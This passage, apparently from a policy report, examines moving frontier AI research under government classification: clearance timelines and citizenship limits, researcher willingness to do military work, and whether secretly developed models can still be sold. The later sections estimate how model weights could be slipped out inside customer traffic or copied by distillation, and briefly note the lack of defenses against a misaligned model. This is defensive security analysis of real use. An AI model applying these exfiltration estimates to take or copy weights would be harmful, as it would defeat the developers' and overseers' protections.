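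In June 2026 the government briefly showed what excluding foreign staff might look like. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, causing the 18-day outage that Rasser described. It also stopped its own foreign staff from using them. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at all American developers from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

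Clearance rules would exclude even more people than the Commerce Department's letter did, because they bar permanent residents, whom export law doesn't count as foreign persons.

### The citizenship rule and its exceptions

Executive Order 12968 of 1995 limits eligibility for classified information to US citizens, as ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains. The main exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which an agency may grant in rare cases to a non-citizen with an unusual skill or urgently needed expertise. The agency generally has to show that nobody with a clearance could do the job.

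The order restricts these authorizations to specific projects. Recipients may see only what the government would release to their own countries, and investigators must be able to check the last ten years of their lives. Contractors' employees can't get one for Top Secret information. A British chip designer might get one for work at the Secret level, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly wouldn't, because the government would be classifying AI methods largely to keep them from China.

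Researchers could become citizens first, but they normally need five years as permanent residents to qualify. Hindustan Times' *US citizenship approvals plunge 72%; with staggering 13-month average wait time* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that approvals fell by 72 percent in the first eight months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Citizenship takes an average of nearly 13 months and a Top Secret clearance another eight, so an eligible permanent resident who applied today would wait almost two years to start secret work. Someone on a temporary visa would have to get permanent residence first.

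### How long a clearance takes

An initial Top Secret clearance for a company's employee takes 243 days on average, according to official 2026 figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a trade site. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97, and adjudication (the decision whether to grant the clearance) 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. Older figures covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases, so the new averages don't necessarily mean the process has slowed.

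The government as a whole seems to clear people faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 148 days in early 2026 for high-risk positions, including those that need Top Secret clearances. But this figure apparently leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, and it includes government employees, so 243 days is the better guide for an AI company.

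All these numbers are shaky. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide from the job board ClearedJobs.Net, a December 2025 government audit found 86 percent of agencies' timeliness data inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20 percent. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances increased from 2022 to 2025.

The backlog is growing again too. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the investigations, had about 98,000 cases pending in January 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's main report gives a mid-year figure of 121,000, but its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* for the same quarter gives more than 152,000. The two figures may cover different kinds of case.

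Clearing one AI company's staff would add little to the agency's workload. The agency carried out about 142,800 Top Secret investigations in the 2025 fiscal year, ClearanceJobs reported, so 3,000 more would be an increase of about 2 percent. Five companies of that size would add about a tenth, and the government could have their staff investigated first.

AI may speed up the investigations. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who described using AI for many tiny decisions and then passing the results to a person. But investigation accounts for only 97 of the 243 days. Even if it took no time, a Top Secret clearance would still take 146 days on average unless the agency also sped up adjudication.

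About 80 percent of workers in the government's vetting system can start before a final decision, after a preliminary check that recently averaged 24 days for high-risk positions. The 80 percent figure comes from incomplete data and includes many jobs that don't involve secrets. Contractors also use a separate kind of temporary eligibility, but the government publishes no processing time for it, according to *DCSA Processing Times*. The officials in charge of a compartment might not accept the preliminary check or the temporary eligibility.

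### A company with 3,000 technical staff

Suppose a developer wants to do all its frontier research under Top Secret rules, and an agency has agreed to sponsor its staff. How many could work on day one, after six months and after a year? The calculation needs several assumptions:

- **Staff:** 3,000 researchers and engineers need access. This leaves out salespeople and others who wouldn't, but also the cloud companies' technicians, some of whom would.
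- **Citizenship:** Half the staff aren't citizens, and none of them gets an exception. The published estimates are loose enough that 30 or 70 percent would also be plausible.
- **Existing clearances:** 100 of the 1,500 citizens already have one that the agency will accept.
- **Refusals:** The government turns down 10 percent of the other 1,400. This is a guess, and may be too high. But the usual concerns in RAND's 2026 guide to vetting include foreign contacts, dual citizenship and drug use, which might rule out more AI researchers than typical defense workers.
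- **Waiting time:** The average is 243 days. Individual cases vary, so 40 percent of successful applicants finish within six months and 85 percent within a year.

The table shows the results, rounded to the nearest ten, and what happens when one assumption changes. If the average wait were half as long, 85 percent would finish within six months and about 98 percent within a year.

| Assumptions | Day one | Six months | One year | Eventually |
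|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 600 | 1,170 | 1,360 |
| 30 percent non-citizens | 100 | 820 | 1,630 | 1,900 |
| 70 percent non-citizens | 100 | 390 | 710 | 820 |
| No refusals | 100 | 660 | 1,290 | 1,500 |
| Half the waiting time | 100 | 1,170 | 1,330 | 1,360 |

After a year, fewer than 40 percent of the staff could work on the classified research. Waiting time matters most in the first six months, but by the end of the year the share of non-citizens matters far more. Lowering that share from 70 to 30 percent more than doubles the number of people who can work on the research, while eliminating refusals adds only about 120 people to the basic case.

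Temporary access would help with the wait. If the government granted it to 80 percent of the 1,400 applicants within a few weeks, about 1,200 people could be at work well before the six months were up. It would not help the 1,500 non-citizens.

The company could move those 1,500 people to unclassified work, but they would still know the methods they had helped develop. Some would probably leave. Just Security identifies China as the main alternative destination for such researchers and notes that Beijing actively recruits them. The rule is meant to keep these methods from China, but it could lead some of the people who know them to move there.

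### Vetting without clearances

The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues would let a company keep its foreign staff, because it replaces government clearances with five tiers of private vetting. Monitoring ranges from occasional criminal record checks and account audits at the lowest tier to close observation of the weight custodians' activity in the most sensitive systems. New staff can work while the company vets them if it takes extra precautions. A company of 3,000 could therefore keep most of its people working from the first day, though the draft's escort rules might still exclude many of them from the protected rooms.

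The private scheme is weakest against the spies it most needs to catch, because a company can't check whether an intelligence agency has seen an applicant meeting a foreign spy. The government also keeps checking people after it clears them, using a continuous vetting system that automatically searches records for new warning signs. The system has about 984,000 enrollments from industry, according to ClearanceJobs.

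The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two ways to screen staff for the most sensitive jobs. A company could run the five-tier scheme alone, or it could partner with the government, which would investigate the company's staff and decide whom to trust. The task force thinks the partnership would give the strongest assurance but might require new law.

The government has offered some help with vetting. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on securing the most advanced models, and mentions "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security suggests that agencies could keep sensitive information to themselves and send companies only a recommendation about each person's access. That would protect intelligence sources, but a company couldn't tell whether a negative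 recommendation was based on solid evidence or just on something like a relative's job in Beijing.

Discrimination law gives a private company less freedom to favor citizens than a defense contractor has. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally bars employers from rejecting refugees, people with asylum and recent permanent residents because they aren't citizens, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also forbids discrimination by national origin, with an exception for jobs that have security requirements under a statute or executive order. A company that adopted SL5 voluntarily would probably not qualify for these exceptions, so reserving the top tier for citizens or excluding everyone born in China would be risky.

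The company could instead screen people by what they do. American arms export rules already allow some transfers to foreign employees if the employer screens them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there or continuing business ties. Just Security recommends that AI companies adapt this approach and investigate people more closely as their access increases. This is fairer than a ban, but it would still heavily burden Chinese researchers who visit their parents in China, and some of them might sue.

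In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character and background must describe the inquiry to that person in writing, get their written permission, and offer them a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it is about. Congress could override the state rules for a small number of sensitive jobs.

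Good vetting wouldn't exempt a company from export law. The company may need a separate license for each foreign employee who works with controlled technology, and has to keep the employee away from that work until the license arrives. The government's policy is to deny licenses for sharing weapons-related technical data with Chinese nationals. A company might therefore have to exclude them from tests of what a model knows about biological or chemical weapons, even if it trusted them completely.

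### The arrest at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room where staff often discussed confidential research and product plans. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reported that staff found the device on September 30, plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI later determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier.

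According to the criminal complaint, the engineer had used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met. The complaint also alleges that he returned to the room on October 5 and looked behind the television, and that the company's security staff found a similar device in his bag that day. Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept oral communications, but no court has found him guilty.

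The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the complaint against the employee doesn't explain why he wanted the recordings. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he was trying to record conversations, which limits on copying weights can't protect.

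The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* reports that the complaint describes the engineer as a permanent resident since September 2020. Rules based on the export-law definition of a foreign person wouldn't have covered him. A clearance requirement would have kept him out, along with every other permanent resident, but one case can't show how many of them are dangerous. Cleared citizens have also spied for foreign governments. A ban on personal electronics, with inspections at the door, would have made it harder for anyone, citizen or not, to bring in a recording device. SCIFs already have such rules, and a private company can adopt them without clearing any employees.

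### What the wartime émigrés show

The Manhattan Project relied on foreign scientists whom today's rules would exclude. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, a year after Italy had declared war on the United States. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, became an American citizen only in March 1943. Army investigators had advised in 1940 against employing either man on secret work, but officials overruled them.

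A president could make similar exceptions today, because the citizenship rule is in an executive order, which the president can amend without Congress. An amendment could, for example, let an agency clear a permanent resident for one AI compartment after a full investigation. But the floated ban on foreign staff suggests that some officials would rather tighten the rules.

The wartime precedent also has limits. Many of the émigrés had fled fascist governments and badly wanted them to lose. Most Chinese AI researchers came to the United States to study or work, and many have family in China whom the government there could threaten. Officials also knew the leading émigrés individually, whereas the company in the example would have 1,500 non-citizens to assess. The wartime system also made serious mistakes, most famously with Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team who spied for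 the Soviet Union.

### Would fewer people be enough?

The shortage of cleared staff is manageable if a company clears only the small core of people who have direct access to the weights. In the example, the company would have 100 cleared people on the first day and about 600 after six months, which should be enough to guard and operate the machines. RAND's third security level already requires that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights.

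A core of researchers is harder to assemble. If the company picked its 300 best researchers and half weren't citizens, it would have to replace 150 of them with people it rated lower. Limited Access Authorizations might let it keep a few of the 150, at the Secret level. The core would also need ideas from the other 2,700 employees, who would keep making discoveries outside the compartment.

AI systems, which don't need citizenship or clearances, may eventually do much of the research, and the number of people who can be cleared would then matter much less. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. They also quote Amodei's statement in January 2026 that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its next generation autonomously.

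In the example, the 1,170 people cleared after a year would need to be about 2.6 times as productive to match the original 3,000. The 600 cleared after six months would need to be five times as productive. AI could plausibly raise productivity that much if the developers are right about their models. But a competitor that kept all its staff could use the same kind of AI, so the classified company would still be at a disadvantage. The disadvantage would shrink if computing power became the main limit on research and extra people added little.

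Even then, someone has to decide what the models should investigate and whether to believe their results. Those jobs need experienced researchers, many of whom are foreign. Each remaining person would also control far more work than a researcher does today, so a spy could do more damage. The models would need monitoring too, but the first version of the standard from Thiergart and colleagues contains no defenses designed specifically against a misaligned model.

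## Would AI researchers work in secret for the government?

A researcher who could get a security clearance might not want one. She might object to helping the military, keeping her work secret, having investigators examine her private life, or losing pay and shares. Not every plan would involve all four. If a private company adopted SL5 to protect its weights, some staff would have to accept vetting and report their travel, but they could keep their shares and wouldn't have to build anything for the Pentagon. A move to a government laboratory could involve all four.

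### What surveys have found

There is little research on this beyond anecdotal case studies, as *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) points out. The most relevant survey, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), is more than six years old. Aiken, Kagan and Page ran it for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), emailing about 4,000 people with AI skills at American AI companies between March and May 2020 and getting 160 responses. Asked how they felt about working on "an AI project funded by a DOD grant or contract", 38 percent of respondents were positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and just under a quarter were negative.

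The answers depended heavily on what the military wanted to do. In an experiment within the survey, 86 percent of those offered a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief were willing to work on it. Only 42 percent were willing to work on headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, but that was just eight of the 19 people offered that project.

Secrecy bothered respondents less than military use did. When asked about the downsides of defense work, they most often chose discomfort with how the department might use it. Many also chose paperwork, clearance and classification requirements, or limits on publishing. Clearance and classification were a single answer, so we can't tell whether respondents objected to being investigated or to keeping secrets. Only 6 percent of the critics of defense work chose that combined answer, a smaller share than among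 respondents who liked the work. The critics already had a bigger reason to refuse, but this difference suggests that secrecy may put off some of the people a secret project would most hope to recruit.

RAND surveyed 1,178 people in 2021, including software engineers at large Silicon Valley companies and at defense contractors. According to CSET's comparison of this survey with another, most respondents were comfortable with a wide variety of military uses, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. RAND asked what people were comfortable with the military doing, which is easier to accept than doing the work themselves. Only about 1 percent of the people RAND contacted replied, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

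Younger people may be less concerned about military uses of their work. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Among the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 48 percent had no concern about their labor being used for military purposes and 30 percent were concerned or strongly concerned. They guessed that only 17 percent of their field shared that concern. Respondents ranked pay first and ethics last among the listed considerations in choosing a job. But many were worried about finding any job, and an experienced AI researcher with several offers can be more selective.

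None of these surveys asked whether respondents would do their own AI research inside a classified facility. How researchers have acted when their employers took military contracts is probably a better guide, though still an indirect one.

### Google after Project Maven

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. People cited this for years as evidence that AI engineers could veto military work.

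Google has since reversed almost all of this. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), an engineer who resigned over Maven says the company then closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, making it harder for staff to organize. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026), the Pentagon launched a platform powered by Google's Gemini in December 2025 and got Gemini agents for unclassified work in March 2026. In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

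### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

By then the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to let the military use Claude as it wished. Anthropic held to two conditions, which Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) describes as no fully autonomous weapons and no mass surveillance of Americans. According to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon's spokesman replied that no company would dictate how the Pentagon made operational decisions. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and told defense contractors to stop using its products too, and Anthropic sued.

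Anthropic objected to particular uses of Claude, but not to military work in general or to secrecy. The military had been using Claude to sort through data and identify potential targets, according to *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, a Washington Post story reprinted in News India Times.

Employees of Anthropic's competitors took its side. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the same two uses. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* counted 175 signers at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI. The numbers soon rose to more than 600 and 90, according to Anadolu Agency's *OpenAI ve Google çalışanlarından Pentagon'un yapay zeka taleplerine karşı açık mektup*. Unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent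 company, Alphabet, wrote a similar letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). In March, more than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

OpenAI nevertheless announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. At least one senior employee resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Staff and customers could still embarrass a company into changing its terms, but not into giving up the contract.

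### What a few signed and what most did

In an April 2026 letter, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, objected directly to secrecy. They asked Google to refuse all classified work, because otherwise the company could neither see nor stop harmful uses of its AI. Google signed the Pentagon agreement within hours. The contract says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google can't veto lawful uses and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

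The table compares the main letters with the size of the workforce. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and has roughly 190,000 now.

| Letter | Signers | Rough share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Against Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 at Google | 5 percent of Alphabet |
| Against DeepMind's military contracts, 2024 | 200 at DeepMind | 5 percent of DeepMind |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Over 600 at Google and 90 at OpenAI | 0.3 percent of Alphabet, perhaps 2 percent of OpenAI |
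| Against classified work, April 2026 | Over 600 at Google, later about 1,000 | 0.3 to 0.5 percent of Alphabet |

Most of Alphabet's staff don't work on AI research, so these percentages understate opposition among AI researchers. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* gives the 5 percent figure for 2024, which implies that DeepMind had about 4,000 staff. Even if all 1,000 signers of the April letter had worked there, they would have been a quarter of its staff, and the large majority signed nothing and kept working.

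Some of that majority presumably approved of the deal or didn't care, but one DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues didn't know about the letter because Google had never clearly announced that it was negotiating. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London, said people feared retaliation if they spoke out, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google says its policies forbid retaliation. In May, DeepMind's British staff asked the company to recognize two unions, hoping to end military use of its AI by the United States and Israel, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

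Few people are publicly known to have resigned. A Google director left over the Pentagon contracts in June, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, left the same month. Liguori and another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, followed in October, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to.

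A few resignations can still matter if the right people resign. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, writes that he thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen if ten people it couldn't easily replace were ready to quit. He tried to get Dean to use his influence, and he sent DeepMind's head a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Google signed the Pentagon deal without adopting the proposal. Dean left in August to found a company with three colleagues, but no public information connects his departure to the deal.

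Military work continued throughout. In September, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described records The Intercept had sued to get, which documented a close relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

All these protests were about how the Pentagon might use finished models. A program that only protected research from foreign spies would probably meet less resistance. But classification would make it harder for researchers to find out what the government did with their work, so even a defensive program would need their trust. Of the CSET respondents who answered a question about trust in 2020, more than 75 percent trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted the US military. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has probably reduced trust in the military further.

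### Publishing and private life

AI researchers publish partly because papers are the main public record of what they can do. A company hiring from a competitor can't see a candidate's internal work, but it can read their papers. Foreign researchers also use publications as evidence when they apply for American green cards for people of extraordinary ability.

The leading companies had cut back on publishing long before any government asked them to. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, architecture and training methods, citing competition and safety. That year, Google reportedly began holding back AI papers until it had turned the results into products. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI.

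Secrecy can hurt recruitment. Apple started letting its AI researchers publish in 2016, after its secrecy had made them hard to recruit, and some researchers reportedly left DeepMind because of its stricter rules. Yet OpenAI and Google kept hiring many of the best people in the field after the companies stopped publishing their most important methods. Pay rose steeply over the same period, so it's hard to say how many people would have stayed away without the raises. New hires at frontier AI developers can now expect to have to keep secrets.

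Classification is more demanding than commercial secrecy. A company's training method may be common knowledge within two years, and a researcher who moves to a competitor takes her general skills with her. California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. Government secrets can last for decades, and revealing them can be a crime. People who have had access to compartmented intelligence must also submit related writing for official review for the rest of their lives.

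The evidence is weakest on how researchers would respond to personal intrusion. To work in a compartment, they would have to take polygraphs, report their travel, and answer questions about their finances and mental health on a clearance form. Several million Americans have accepted a clearance, so many people evidently tolerate most of these conditions, but they chose jobs that required them, whereas AI researchers would be accepting them to keep jobs they already had. The burden would be greatest for researchers with family abroad, who would have to report ordinary visits and might worry about losing their own jobs because of a relative's job.

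### Pay and equity

National laboratories pay well by most standards but can't match what AI companies pay. Livermore has typically advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $250,000 for machine learning researchers. OpenAI's stock compensation alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. Meta reportedly offered a few leading researchers packages worth more than $100 million that year.

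The shares could lose much of their value, and an average doesn't show the large differences between employees. Still, a government that moved the research into its own laboratories would be asking many people to give up most of their income. Researchers who kept their shares could also face conflict-of-interest restrictions, because federal employees generally can't work on matters that affect companies whose shares they own. That law doesn't cover the contractors' employees who staff most national laboratories, but the laboratories have their own rules.

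Researchers would lose much less if the government classified work inside the companies, since they could keep their salaries and shares. But the shares might lose value if classification stopped the company from selling its best models. Some senior researchers have already made enough money to afford either working for the government at a laboratory salary or quitting.

### Why they might come

In 1943, J. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded many of the country's best physicists to move to a remote mesa in New Mexico, where the army censored their mail and restricted their travel. Many went because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Scientists had begun keeping research secret voluntarily before the Manhattan Project existed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts that Leo Szilard withheld a paper from publication in February 1940 and that others followed.

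The physicists bargained over their terms even in wartime. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi objected to a plan to make the scientists at Los Alamos army officers, and Bacher joined on the condition that he would resign if the laboratory became military, which it never did. Rabi advised the project but never moved to Los Alamos, partly because he didn't want a bomb to be the culmination of three centuries of physics. After the war, many of the scientists went back to their universities.

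A belief that China was about to win a race for superintelligence might have a similar effect today, but probably mostly on researchers who already view defense work positively. In the CSET survey, 40 percent of those who were positive about defense work said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9 percent of those who were negative.

In June 2025 the Army Reserve swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product, and Bob McGrew, its former head of research. The roles were part-time, so accepting them showed a willingness to help the military but not a willingness to give up a career in industry.

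In 2020, the benefits of defense work that respondents chose most often were interesting problems and access to unique resources. One wrote that only the Defense Department had "deep enough pockets" for big, cutting-edge research. That was doubtful even then, and it is clearly wrong now that the largest commercial campus has at least 30 times El Capitan's power. The government could use computing power to attract researchers only if it built more than the companies have or took over some of theirs.

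### Where they might go instead

If the government classified the work of just one company, its researchers could join another American company or start their own, as Dean did. Their departure would weaken the project and might spread its methods to less secure places. If Congress classified all frontier research, researchers who refused to work in secret would have to change fields or go abroad. The broader rule would keep more researchers in the project, but more of those who left would join foreign laboratories.

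Leaving American industry is easiest for researchers who already live abroad. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and European developers such as Mistral in Paris would no doubt be glad to hire its staff. Some researchers have gone to China. Wu Yonghui left a senior position at Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The same year, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for DeepMind said that Anthropic's hostile statements about China were a large part of why he left. He stayed in American industry, but an openly anti-Chinese national project would have given him a stronger reason to leave it.

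Most American researchers would probably be reluctant to emigrate to avoid a security clearance, especially since the best-equipped AI companies are in the United States. No survey or precedent shows how many would leave.

The example of the company with 3,000 technical staff shows roughly how much refusals could reduce the number of people cleared. The company could eventually get 1,360 people cleared if every citizen applied. If a quarter of the citizens without clearances refused, about the share of CSET respondents who disliked defense work, it would have about 1,045. If 58 percent refused, as with the battlefield headsets, it would have about 630. That would be a loss of about 730 people, on top of the larger loss of the 1,500 non-citizens whom the rules exclude.

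The government could reduce refusals by limiting how it would use the work. About 40 percent of respondents in 2020 said that purely defensive projects, or stronger commitments on safety and privacy, would make them more willing. After Google's contract, researchers would probably want to know who could enforce such a promise inside a classified program, where they might never learn that someone had broken it.

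## Can a model be developed in secret and sold to the public?

Customers and investors pay for the salaries and computing that draw researchers to AI companies, and both expect the companies to sell their best models. To sell a model, a company has to put copies of its weights in many data centers and let strangers query it, and officials running a secret program would want to avoid both.

### What customers pay

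Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $17 billion of it in the third quarter, according to press reports on its stock market filings collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). These are the industry's most reliable figures, because a company that misstates its results in such a filing risks lawsuits and penalties. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the filings also show more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over 12 months. More than half of the Fortune 500 were among them, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

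OpenAI is still private, and its figures reach the public mostly through leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* relies on one unnamed person for the US$10 billion figure, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently. In October, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) described reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $50 billion and that the company expected $70 billion by the end of the year. Annualized revenue was still at $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

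OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, though no outsider has checked the number.

Anthropic's sales covered nearly all of its operating costs in the third quarter, when it lost $567 million on operations. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion, so investors or earlier savings had to cover about half of its costs. But investors fund these companies because they expect sales to grow. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, and the public probably wouldn't have paid that much for shares in a company that couldn't sell its best product. The companies have also made large commitments to suppliers. OpenAI has agreed to buy around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and it would probably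 still owe much of that if the government restricted its sales.

Together the two companies earned about $27 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $108 billion a year. The United States spent about $106 billion on all its intelligence programs in the 2024 fiscal year. A government that classified the companies' new models wouldn't have to replace all their revenue, because the companies could keep selling older models. But sales depend heavily on new models. According to the Journal's story, OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and slowed after users gave GPT-6.2 a lukewarm reception.

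### How much data leaves lawfully

A cap on outgoing data might protect the weights in a research facility, but it works badly for a public service, which sends its customers a lot of text.

Suppose a developer sends its customers one trillion output tokens a day. At 4 bytes each, that is 4 terabytes a day, or an average of about 46 megabytes a second across all its sites. This lawful traffic is about 46 times the illustrative cap of 1 megabyte a second used earlier for a 2-terabyte model. It would use up RAND's suggested SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes a month in about 18 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger service.

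| Output tokens a day (illustrative) | Data sent a day | Average rate | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 400 gigabytes | 4.6 megabytes a second | 5 days |
| 1 trillion | 4 terabytes | 46 megabytes a second | 12 hours |
| 5 trillion | 20 terabytes | 231 megabytes a second | 2.4 hours |

Judging by published traffic figures, a trillion tokens a day is a reasonable round number for a large developer. OpenAI's service for programmers was processing 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, or 8.6 trillion a day, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. A year later, Google's equivalent was handling nearly 32 billion a minute, or 46 trillion a day, according to a statement by its chief executive reported in O'Shei's *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* (2026).

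These totals include users' input, which is usually much longer than the answer, and O'Shei thinks a significant portion of Google's total comes from its own search and office products. If only one token in 20 was sent to a user, Google's output would be about 2.3 trillion tokens a day, spread over several models.

A thief could hide in traffic like this. In the one-trillion example, one who added 1 percent to the outgoing data could copy all 2 terabytes in 50 days, or the 250-gigabyte version, which might still be dangerous, in about six days.

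The company could spread the service over 50 sites, which would bring each one down to just under 1 megabyte a second. But it would have 50 copies of the weights to guard, and a thief who got into several sites could take a different part of the model from each. Commercial service already spreads weights widely. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that Anthropic trains and runs its models with all three major cloud providers and on several kinds of chip, and points out that the weights are only as secure as the weakest of these.

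Compression would help somewhat. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes that text compresses extremely well while weights generally don't, so a defender who compresses the answers can set a tighter cap without hurting customers. But even with answers compressed tenfold, the company in the example would still need 4.6 megabytes a second. Traffic has also surely grown much faster than the size of the largest models. Exame's *O paradoxo dos tokens* (2026) cites an estimate that output tokens worldwide increased 30-fold between January 2025 and April 2026.

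### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. The copy is usually worse overall, but it can come close to the original on the kinds of task the questions covered. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Their terms of service forbid customers from distilling the models, but this may not deter a company in another country.

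Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, the answers came to 64 gigabytes, or 23 minutes of the traffic in the example. A data cap loose enough for a public service couldn't have prevented the collection.

A company can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are, closing suspicious accounts and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. It can't rule distillation out, because useful answers are also useful training data. The copyist still needs computing power and a decent model to start from, and doesn't learn how the developer trained the original. But distillation doesn't require that knowledge, so classifying the training methods would do little to prevent it.

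### Is the product secret too?

Suppose a company uses a classified method to train a model under a government contract. Officials would have to decide whether the weights are classified too. Under the 2009 executive order, new material inherits a classification if it restates classified information or contains it in a new form. Officials could reasonably call the weights unclassified, because nobody can read a training method off a list of a trillion numbers. They could also reasonably classify them, because anyone with the weights can see the model's architecture, and an expert might infer more.

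Whether a model developed in secret could be sold would depend partly on what it was trained on. AI companies increasingly use their models to do AI research, and a model is more helpful with a company's code if it has trained on that code. If the code is classified, a model trained on it might repeat it to a customer. The company would have to keep that model for internal use and train another one, without the classified code, to sell.

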